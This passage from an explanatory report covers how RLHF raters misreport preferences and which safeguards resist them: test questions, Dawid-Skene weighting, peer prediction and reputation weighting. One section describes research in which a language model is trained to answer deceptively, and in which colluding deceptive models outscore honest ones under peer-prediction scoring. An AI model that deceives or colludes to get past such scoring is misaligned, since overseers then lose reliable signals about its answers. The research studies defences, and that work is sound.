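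Raters who take a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, do more harm than raters who click at random. If 30% of clicks follow that shortcut, a long answer will beat an equally good short one 65% of the time. The reward model then scores the long answer 0.6 points higher for length alone, and training pushes the chatbot towards long answers.

Other raters want to please the client who checks their work and decides whether to send more. Say 60 of 100 raters prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, but half of those 60 pick the refusal because they guess that the client wants it. The refusal then wins by 70 to 30. This may do no harm if the client only wants its own guidelines applied. But a client that wanted independent opinions has instead collected guesses about its own, and the high agreement between raters will look like confirmation. This effect is inferred from the raters'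 incentive rather than measured.

A rater who wants to steer the model has no reason to lie about most questions, so the false picks will cluster on the few topics the rater cares about. Their direction will depend on what the rater expects others to say, as in the earlier example of the rater who gave a 10 to raise an average.

Someone promoting a company's chatbot will favour its answers whatever they contain. On a public ranking, this directly raises the company's position. In training data the effect is less predictable, because a reward model normally receives the text of an answer but not which chatbot wrote it. It can only learn to reward features typical of that company's answers, such as their layout or tone.

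### How one rater can gain by lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the finished language model to suit their own tastes. It assumes that every answer has measurable features and that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of those features, with weights only the rater knows. Each rater labels a fixed set of comparisons and can label them as if the weights were different. The developer wants to maximize average satisfaction.

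The simplest example has two raters and two answers, with each answer scored on detail and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
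| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The developer chooses A if both raters are honest, but chooses B if the first rater labels comparisons as if warmth were a fault. Choosing B raises the first rater's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second rater's to zero.

Raters never state their weights, so they can exaggerate them only through the answers they pick. Under the standard formula for RLHF, the more strongly people prefer an answer, the more often they pick it. The first rater would pick B over A 56% of the time if honest, but picks it 68% of the time when pretending to dislike warmth. The second rater picks A 62% of the time, so the lie cuts A's share of all picks from 53% to 47%.

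A similar lie defeats a method designed to protect the least satisfied rater. In the worst case, one liar among many raters can ruin the model for everyone else. For example, all raters but one might mildly want accuracy, and the only alternative to an accurate answer might be a useless one full of exclamation marks. If the remaining rater likes the useless answer very slightly better and claims to love exclamation marks, which nobody actually cares about, the developer deploys the useless answer. The proof depends on the other raters' preferences being so weak that, added together, they count for no more than the strongest preference one person can claim.

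### What it costs to make lying pointless

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof version of RLHF can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the achievable satisfaction, however much data the developer collects. The proof relies on a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. They showed that if a deterministic voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and nobody ever gains by voting falsely, then one voter is a dictator whose first choice always wins.

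Suppose ten raters vote on answers as if they were candidates. The dictator gets a satisfaction of 1 from one answer and almost 1 from a second. The other nine raters get almost nothing from the dictator's favourite and 1 from the second. The rule picks the favourite, for a total satisfaction of about 1, although the second answer would give nearly 10. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't remove the problem. If each rater has a different favourite but they all share the same second choice, every draw gives a total of about 1 instead of nearly 10.

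To do better, the researchers add an assumption that excludes such cases. They suppose that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others. Their rule, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works in four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's picks. This gives an estimated weight for every feature, known as a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
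2. Put a margin of error around each rater's weights.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Because of the margins, the result is a range of possible medians.
4. Score every candidate model by the lowest satisfaction it could produce within that range, and deploy the one with the highest score.

Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1. If the first rater exaggerates from −1 to −5, the average drops from 0.34 to −0.46, and a developer who used it would make the model colder. The median stays at 0.5, as it would if the first rater gave any other weight below 0.5. Since the developer can adjust warmth separately, only the sign of the median matters, and a rater whose true weight has the opposite sign can't change it by misreporting.

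If the developer knew exactly what weights each rater was reporting, the rule would be fully strategyproof. In practice the developer estimates them from clicks, and an estimation error can flip the sign of a median, which leaves some room for manipulation. The most a rater can gain is proportional to

*κ* · √(*d*/*n*),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each rater labels, and *κ* is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the models that the developer could end up with. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit.

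The rule's cost in quality is the gap between the satisfaction it delivers and the best possible average. This gap is at most proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *κ*\* · *k* · √(*d*/*n*),

where *κ*\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model. The first term comes from using the median in place of the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. These are upper limits, so the real loss could be smaller.

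Two of the assumptions look fragile. Developers can't adjust every feature separately, because more detail usually makes an answer longer, and in the example with answers A and B, the only way to get more detail was to give up warmth. The first term shrinks to zero only if the median approaches the average as more raters join, which needn't happen when preferences are lopsided. If one rater in ten cares strongly about some feature and the rest are indifferent, the median weight is zero no matter how many raters there are, so the minority's preference has no effect.

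### When raters can change only their choices

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary RLHF. It considers a developer who pools all the picks without recording who made them. It also assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, and that users will ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. Under these conditions, it proves that the trained model has exactly the same average effect on each person's satisfaction as a lottery that, for every question, draws a rater at random and gives the answer that rater would pick.

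Suppose every rater always picks the same answer in a given comparison. A rater can then decide only which answer to pick. Picking the worse one only makes the model more likely to give it, so nobody gains by lying, and ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in this case.

Raters who are not perfectly consistent can gain by exaggerating. Someone who mildly prefers an answer and would honestly pick it 60% of the time can pick it every time instead. With ten raters of equal weight, the model will give that answer about 4 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a stronger claim always helps the rater more than a weaker one. But someone who would honestly pick the answer 99% of the time can gain almost nothing by exaggerating, so the problem is small when raters have clear preferences on every question.

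The two papers are compatible. In the example with detail and warmth, the first rater gained by picking B more often than was honest. If both raters had always picked their favourite, the first would already have been choosing B every time and could not have picked it more often.

But the lottery ignores how strongly people feel. If nine raters slightly prefer an answer that badly hurts the tenth, the model gives that answer nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case such a lottery achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible satisfaction. On four sets of real choices, including those of 2,387 people comparing chatbot answers, the loss was limited because preferences weren't that lopsided.

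Their result also requires the finished model to give answers in proportion to the votes, which matters in practice because RLHF pushes a model towards high-scoring answers. If a developer trains the model to give only the top-scoring answer, raters can gain by changing their choices alone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that ordinary RLHF implicitly uses a voting method called the Borda count and that this can reward misreporting. If every rater compares every pair of answers, the Borda winner is the answer that wins the most comparisons.

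Suppose three raters prefer answer B to A to C, and two prefer A to B to C. B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C none, so the developer deploys B. If the two who prefer A claim to prefer C to B, B drops to six wins and A comes first with seven, though neither rater has become more consistent. Under the lottery, the same lie would have made the model choose C over B more often, which those two raters don't want.

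### Paid workers who hand the task to a chatbot

The best measurements concern workers who save effort. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 said they had noticed answers written by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%.

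This is a share of researchers, not of workers, so a researcher who found one such answer in a thousand counts the same as one who found hundreds. The most common clues were writing that sounded like AI and unusually fast work, so the researchers will have missed workers who cheated carefully and probably accused some honest ones. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

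Velutharambath and colleagues also cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of workers rely on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), by Veselovsky and colleagues, estimates that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste roughly halved the rate. The summaries written with a language model were good but resembled one another.

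According to Futurism, which summarised an investigation by the magazine Inc., contributors to a project that the data company Scale AI did for Google submitted so much AI-generated junk that supervisors were advised to screen entries with a detection tool. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies.

Most of these figures are for written text. The rate for preference ratings could be higher, because picking one of two answers leaves no prose to examine, or lower, because a random click is even quicker than asking a chatbot. Picks made with a chatbot may be harder to spot than random ones. If the chatbot tends to favour long answers, everyone who relies on it will too, and a developer who checks whether raters agree would find these raters unusually reliable.

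### Votes and feedback from the public

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies can use for publicity. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how easily dishonest votes could change the ranking. They ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models and cast no votes on the real site.

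Rigging only the contests that included the favoured model was inefficient, because a given model appears in about 1% of them. Moving up one place could take more than 10,000 votes. But all the scores are fitted together, so votes in other contests also affect a model's position. A strategy that used those contests too could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, where 500 would be 0.03% of the total. In one simulation, a small model climbed 15 places after about 27,000 rigged votes and one place after the same number of normal votes.

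The experiment shows that rigging is possible, but not that companies do it, and the live site has defences such as detecting unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues tried several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. The risk isn't limited to publicity, because these votes are the same kind of data that developers use for RLHF.

Companies can also train on the feedback that users give while chatting. Anonymous users have no contract to lose, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't give them performance tests or questions with known answers, as they can with hired raters. A small group could have a large effect on an obscure subject. Suppose a company collects a million ratings, of which only 300 concern a particular medicine, split evenly between two answers. If an organised group adds 200 ratings for one answer, that answer will have 70%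 of the ratings on the subject, though the group supplied only 0.02% of the data. A real developer might filter out such a burst.

### Raters without a settled opinion

Some biased ratings come from raters with no motive of their own. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no real view, and may answer differently when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that such answers are common in RLHF when raters judge matters of value, such as whether an answer is harmful. They distinguish such answers from opinions formed on the spot, which may shift with the wording of the question, and from disagreements about what a word like "helpful" means.

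Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters had only added errors that cancel out, removing them should have changed the results much less. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction, so adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't average out the bias.

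Some of the flips probably have other causes. Removing any group of raters will reverse a few close votes, and inconsistent raters may hold different values from the rest. Even so, the result shows that a strong bias in ratings is not by itself evidence of deceit.

Raters can also have firm opinions based on a mistaken belief about the model. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the short road, but a car that learns this preference and drives imperfectly may drive off the cliff. In an experiment, the researchers changed human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the system's ability.

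Removing inconsistent raters does not stop strategic ones and can increase their influence. A rater who wants to steer the model gains by being more consistent than an honest person with a mild preference. Suppose nine raters honestly pick answer A 60% of the time, and a tenth always picks B. A gets 54% of the votes. If the developer keeps only raters who give the same answer at least 90% of the time, only the tenth rater remains and B gets all the votes.

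### How common deliberate misreporting is

Very little is known about how many raters give false judgements to influence a model. The estimates of around 30% for chatbot use come from writing tasks and cover people who wanted to save time. The ranking simulations do not measure this number either. Counting these raters would be difficult even with full access to the data, because someone who pretends to have a strong preference produces the same clicks as someone who really has one.

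Judging by their incentives, individual paid raters probably try to steer a model less often than they cut corners. A worker who skips the reading immediately saves several minutes. If one of 1,000 equally weighted raters exaggerates a 60% preference to 100%, the model gives the favoured answer only 0.04 percentage points more often. An organised group that targets an obscure subject, or a company that profits from a higher rank, has more to gain from steering, so steering could be common in the ratings on a contested topic even if it is rare across all raters.

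## Which safeguards work on raters?

Researchers designed most safeguards to deal with careless raters. Some also help against raters who guess what the client wants, but a rater who wants to change the model's outputs can get past most safeguards.

### Test questions

Developers can hide questions with known answers among a rater's ordinary work and count how many the rater gets right. Suppose each question offers two answers. A careful rater gets 90% right, and someone who clicks at random gets 50%. A rater who reads half of the questions and clicks at random on the rest gets 70%. The binomial distribution gives each rater's chance of passing:

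| Test questions | Pass mark | Careful rater | Reads half | Clicks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 99% | 42% | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 2% | Almost 0% |

Ten golden questions, which have known answers, catch most raters who click at random, but reliably catching those who read half the questions takes closer to a hundred. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend between a few tens and a hundred. They argue that the questions need answers nobody would dispute and must look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they pick the comparisons an existing reward model is most certain about.

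In a study of 90 raters on the platform Prolific, those who answered every hidden test question correctly did better on their other work than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when the test questions were obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Test questions can also help raters improve. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested several standard methods of quality control on a task where workers drew boxes around objects in images. Quality improved only with openly marked test questions that showed workers how accurate they were.

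If developers pay raters a bonus for passing a test, raters have a reason to do just enough work to pass, which makes the test much less informative. If a rater's effort never changes, the uncertainty about the result shrinks exponentially as the developer adds questions. Liu and colleagues prove that when a rater adjusts to the test, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

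Raters can also learn to recognise the test questions, because developers have a limited supply and reuse them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that pools what workers have seen and flags likely test questions. Workers who used it spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the quality of their work rose overall.

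That result is reassuring about people who work for the money, but a rater who wants to steer the model can answer the test questions honestly and lie elsewhere. Such a rater may not even need to recognise the test questions, because good ones have undisputed answers and steering matters most on disputed topics. A rater who labels 1,000 comparisons and lies only about the 30 that concern one political issue will get the same test score as an honest person if none of the 30 is a test question. More elaborate payment schemes don't solve this. *Double or Nothing* (2014), for example, bases pay on hidden test questions but assumes that workers want to earn as much as possible.

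*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer with no known answers to check against ask a rater some of the same questions twice. A careful rater who chooses one answer over another 90% of the time will repeat their earlier choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who clicks at random. But this check won't catch a rater who gives the same false answer every time.

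### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy without any test questions. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Guess the answer to each question from the majority vote.
2. Calculate how often each rater agrees with these guesses, and treat this as the rater's accuracy.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
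4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate. The first picks answer A and the others pick B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, A now has an 80% chance of being right, although B won the vote. Weighting votes by accuracy in this way works well against careless raters, whose mistakes are scattered.

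The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose ten raters answer 100 questions. Seven always pick the longer answer, which is right 80 times, and the other three are right every time. The majority vote always matches the seven, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100% and the other three raters' accuracy at 80%. Step 3 then gives the seven even more weight, and further rounds never correct the error.

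Raters who know about the method can benefit from siding with the majority. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves this for a standard version of the method. Suppose five raters each have an assumed accuracy of 70%, and four have picked A. If the fifth also picks A, the method gives a 98.6% probability that the fifth is right. If the fifth picks B, the probability is only 7.3%. A fifth rater who is privately sure of B will therefore get a better accuracy estimate by picking A.

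The method also assumes that each question has one correct answer. If three raters in ten honestly prefer shorter answers, it treats their taste as error and reduces their influence. But a rater who lies about 30 comparisons in 1,000 and is accurate on the rest will still look highly reliable.

### Paying raters according to other raters' answers

Peer prediction pays raters for answers that help predict other raters' answers. Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's response is safe or unsafe, and the developer compares each rater with one randomly chosen peer. From earlier work, the developer knows that two honest raters both say "safe" 60% of the time, both say "unsafe" 20% of the time, and disagree 20% of the time. An honest peer therefore says "unsafe" 30% of the time overall, but two thirds of the time when the rater honestly says "unsafe".

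The rater's bonus, in cents, is

100 × log₂(probability of the peer's report given the rater's report / overall probability of the peer's report).

| | Peer says "safe" | Peer says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says "safe" | +29 | −107 |
| Rater says "unsafe" | −107 | +115 |

A rater who thinks the answer is unsafe expects an honest peer to agree two thirds of the time, so saying "unsafe" earns an average of 2/3 × 115 − 1/3 × 107 = 41 cents, while saying "safe" would lose an average of 62 cents. A rater who thinks the answer is safe earns an average of 10 cents by saying so and would lose an average of 75 cents by lying. No rater gains by lying as long as the others are honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. A fixed base payment can keep total pay above zero.

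If all raters say "unsafe" every time without reading anything, each earns 115 cents, while honest raters average 19. As with honest reporting, no rater wants to deviate alone, because a rater who said "safe" would lose 107 cents.

The developer can remove this reward by recalculating the probabilities from the current reports. When everyone says "unsafe", the peer's report is certain in advance, so the ratio is 1 and the bonus is zero. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a similar rule, in which one or more "experts" supply the probabilities and are scored on how accurate they are. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty gives each participant at least as high a reward as any other equilibrium.

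The theorem assumes that participants base their reports only on their own private opinion, but raters can also see other things, such as an answer's length. If half of the answers are long and all raters call the long ones "safe" and the short ones "unsafe", their reports always match. Each report is then twice as likely given the other rater's report as it is without it, so the bonus is 100 cents, about five times what honest raters earn. The developer can prevent this by taking length into account in the probabilities, but only if they anticipate the shortcut.

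The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know any probabilities. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. The rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% say "unsafe" but the typical prediction was 20%, "unsafe" earns a positive score. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate it and expect to score best by answering honestly. The theory assumes many respondents, and raters can still coordinate their answers.

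Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), online participants played a repeated game. Those paid by peer prediction often coordinated on reports that carried no information, while most of those without such payments told the truth. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices and told some that a donation to charity would depend on a truth serum, a scoring rule meant to reward honesty. Of those told this, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. That suggests more honesty, but respondents couldn't check how the scoring worked, so the announcement itself may have caused the difference.

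Peer prediction may work better when the participants are language models. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then collected answers to the same questions from several copies of a model, one of which was told to deceive. A language model with 135 million parameters scored each answer by how much that answer helped predict the other copies' answers. Training the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the scoring didn't use the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model used as a judge worked less well.

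The method sometimes failed when participants colluded. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. Using a smaller expert model reduced this problem, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The correlation between scores and accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. RLHF often involves questions without a clear answer, so success in mathematics is limited evidence that the method would work for RLHF.

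Peer prediction suits raters who work for money and can't easily coordinate, but it can't deter someone who values influence more than the bonus. In the example above, a rater loses about $1.03 on average by calling an unsafe answer "safe", which is a small expense for a company that wants to promote its chatbot.

### Weighting raters by their record

Hao and Duan propose giving more influence to raters whose past reports proved accurate. Each rater reports a probability, such as a 60% chance that a road is congested, and the platform later learns what happened. It then multiplies the rater's weight by

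1 − *α* × (average squared error),

where *α* controls how quickly weights change. If *α* is 0.1, a rater with an average squared error of 0.04 keeps about 67% of the original weight after 100 rounds. A rater with an error of 0.25 keeps about 8%.

Raters scored by squared error have a reason to report their real belief. A rater who believes congestion has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.33 from reporting 90%, and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Simpler rules can encourage exaggeration. If the platform gave full weight to reports within 20 percentage points of the outcome (0% or 100%), half weight to those within 50 points, and none to the rest, the same rater would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%.

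The rule also limits how much worse the combined forecast can be than the best single rater's. Over *T* rounds with *N* raters, the total extra squared error is at most

3√(*T* ln *N* / 2).

With five raters, this limit is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. Always reporting 50% has a squared error of 0.25, so the guarantee is weak at first. Results can be much better. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

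Hao and Duan also used their rule to train versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model, to tell whether radio channels were in use. The rule did better than the median and several other ways of combining reports. The reports came from radio measurements, not people, so this test doesn't show how human raters would respond.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the platform eventually learns the truth, or at least learns it with few errors, and that raters care only about their total weight or pay. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowd work lacks the kind of verification they use.

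A rater who wants to steer the model could even use the system to gain influence, by reporting accurately on verifiable questions for months to build up weight and then lying about a disputed topic. No outcome would expose the lie, so the rater's weight would not fall. Even on a verifiable question, the penalty could be small. With the step size that Hao and Duan recommend for five raters and 500 rounds, one round of completely false reports lowers a rater's weight by only about 5%. The median-based rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues targets steering more directly but requires many comparisons from each rater.

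### Records that preference datasets leave out

A developer who suspects a problem after collecting ratings needs to know who made each one and under what conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under lasting stress, for example from reading disturbing material, start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Their paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, proposes an audit for this problem.

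Suppose 20% of the ratings come from stressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. The overall share then rises by 3 points. Such a shift is hard to detect, because people who work under the same conditions may make similar choices. For raters in groups of *n* whose answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of raters is the real number divided by

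1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*.

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. With opinion evenly split, the 95% margin of error grows from 3 points to 14, so a 3-point shift would be too small to detect.

These numbers are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements yet. Stressed raters aren't lying, but if everyone at one contractor gave the same false answer, it would distort the data in the same way, and an investigator would need many of the same records to find it.

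Preference datasets normally contain the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. Many also include timestamps, but rater IDs are included less consistently. The datasets usually omit what the rater had seen earlier, how long the rater had been working, when they took breaks, how heavy their workload was, and how the company assigned tasks. To investigate misreporting, a developer would also want to know how the company paid each rater and whether the rater had a stake in the result. With IDs and timestamps, the developer could discover, for instance, that most ratings of answers about one medicine came from accounts that rated nothing else. The developer could otherwise mistake those ratings for ordinary opinions.

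### What carries over from official statistics

| | Officials | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a true value? | Usually, though accepted definitions can differ | Yes for factual questions; for matters of taste, only the rater's honest opinion |
| Is an independent check possible? | Often, with satellites, surveys or repeat measurements | Yes for factual questions; otherwise only by asking other people |
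| Do reporters share a motive? | Often, and it pushes their figures in the same direction | Many want to save time, but those who want to steer may disagree about the direction |
| Can someone change the reward? | Yes, but the same reward may also encourage useful work | Developers can change the pay, but not a rater's interest in the result |

The lesson from Gujarat's reform of pollution audits about who should do the measuring applies well to raters. A developer can assign questions at random, keep people with a stake in a chatbot from rating it, and have other raters repeat some of the work. Random assignment also makes it harder to target a topic. If ten of 1,000 raters want to influence the answers about one medicine, they could supply 200 of its 300 ratings when raters choose their own tasks, but only about three when the developer assigns tasks at random.

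Developers can also look for changes in ratings that follow a change in the reward, as researchers did with vaccination figures. Developers can vary the pay at random, which a government would find much harder to do with its governors' promotion rules. For example, half of the raters could receive a flat fee and the other half a bonus for agreeing with the majority. If the raters offered the bonus pick refusals more often, the bonus is the likely cause. But this experiment can't reveal misreporting by raters who don't care about the bonus.

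Some methods that work badly on officials, such as the median, are more promising for raters. Raters who want to steer a model may be a small minority and may want to steer it in different directions, so they are more likely to stay below the median's breakdown point. This doesn't help when raters take the same shortcut, or when an organised group supplies most of the ratings on an obscure subject.

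Fines and audit corrections carry over to raters only when the question has a verifiable answer. Suppose paid raters choose a cautious answer 70% of the time, while a random sample of users with no stake chooses it 54% of the time. Both groups may be honest, because paid raters may really be more cautious than users. A similar gap between a ministry's vaccination figures and a household survey would suggest that at least one of them was wrong. The developer can still train on the users' choices, but that means choosing whose preferences the model should follow, which an audit can't determine.
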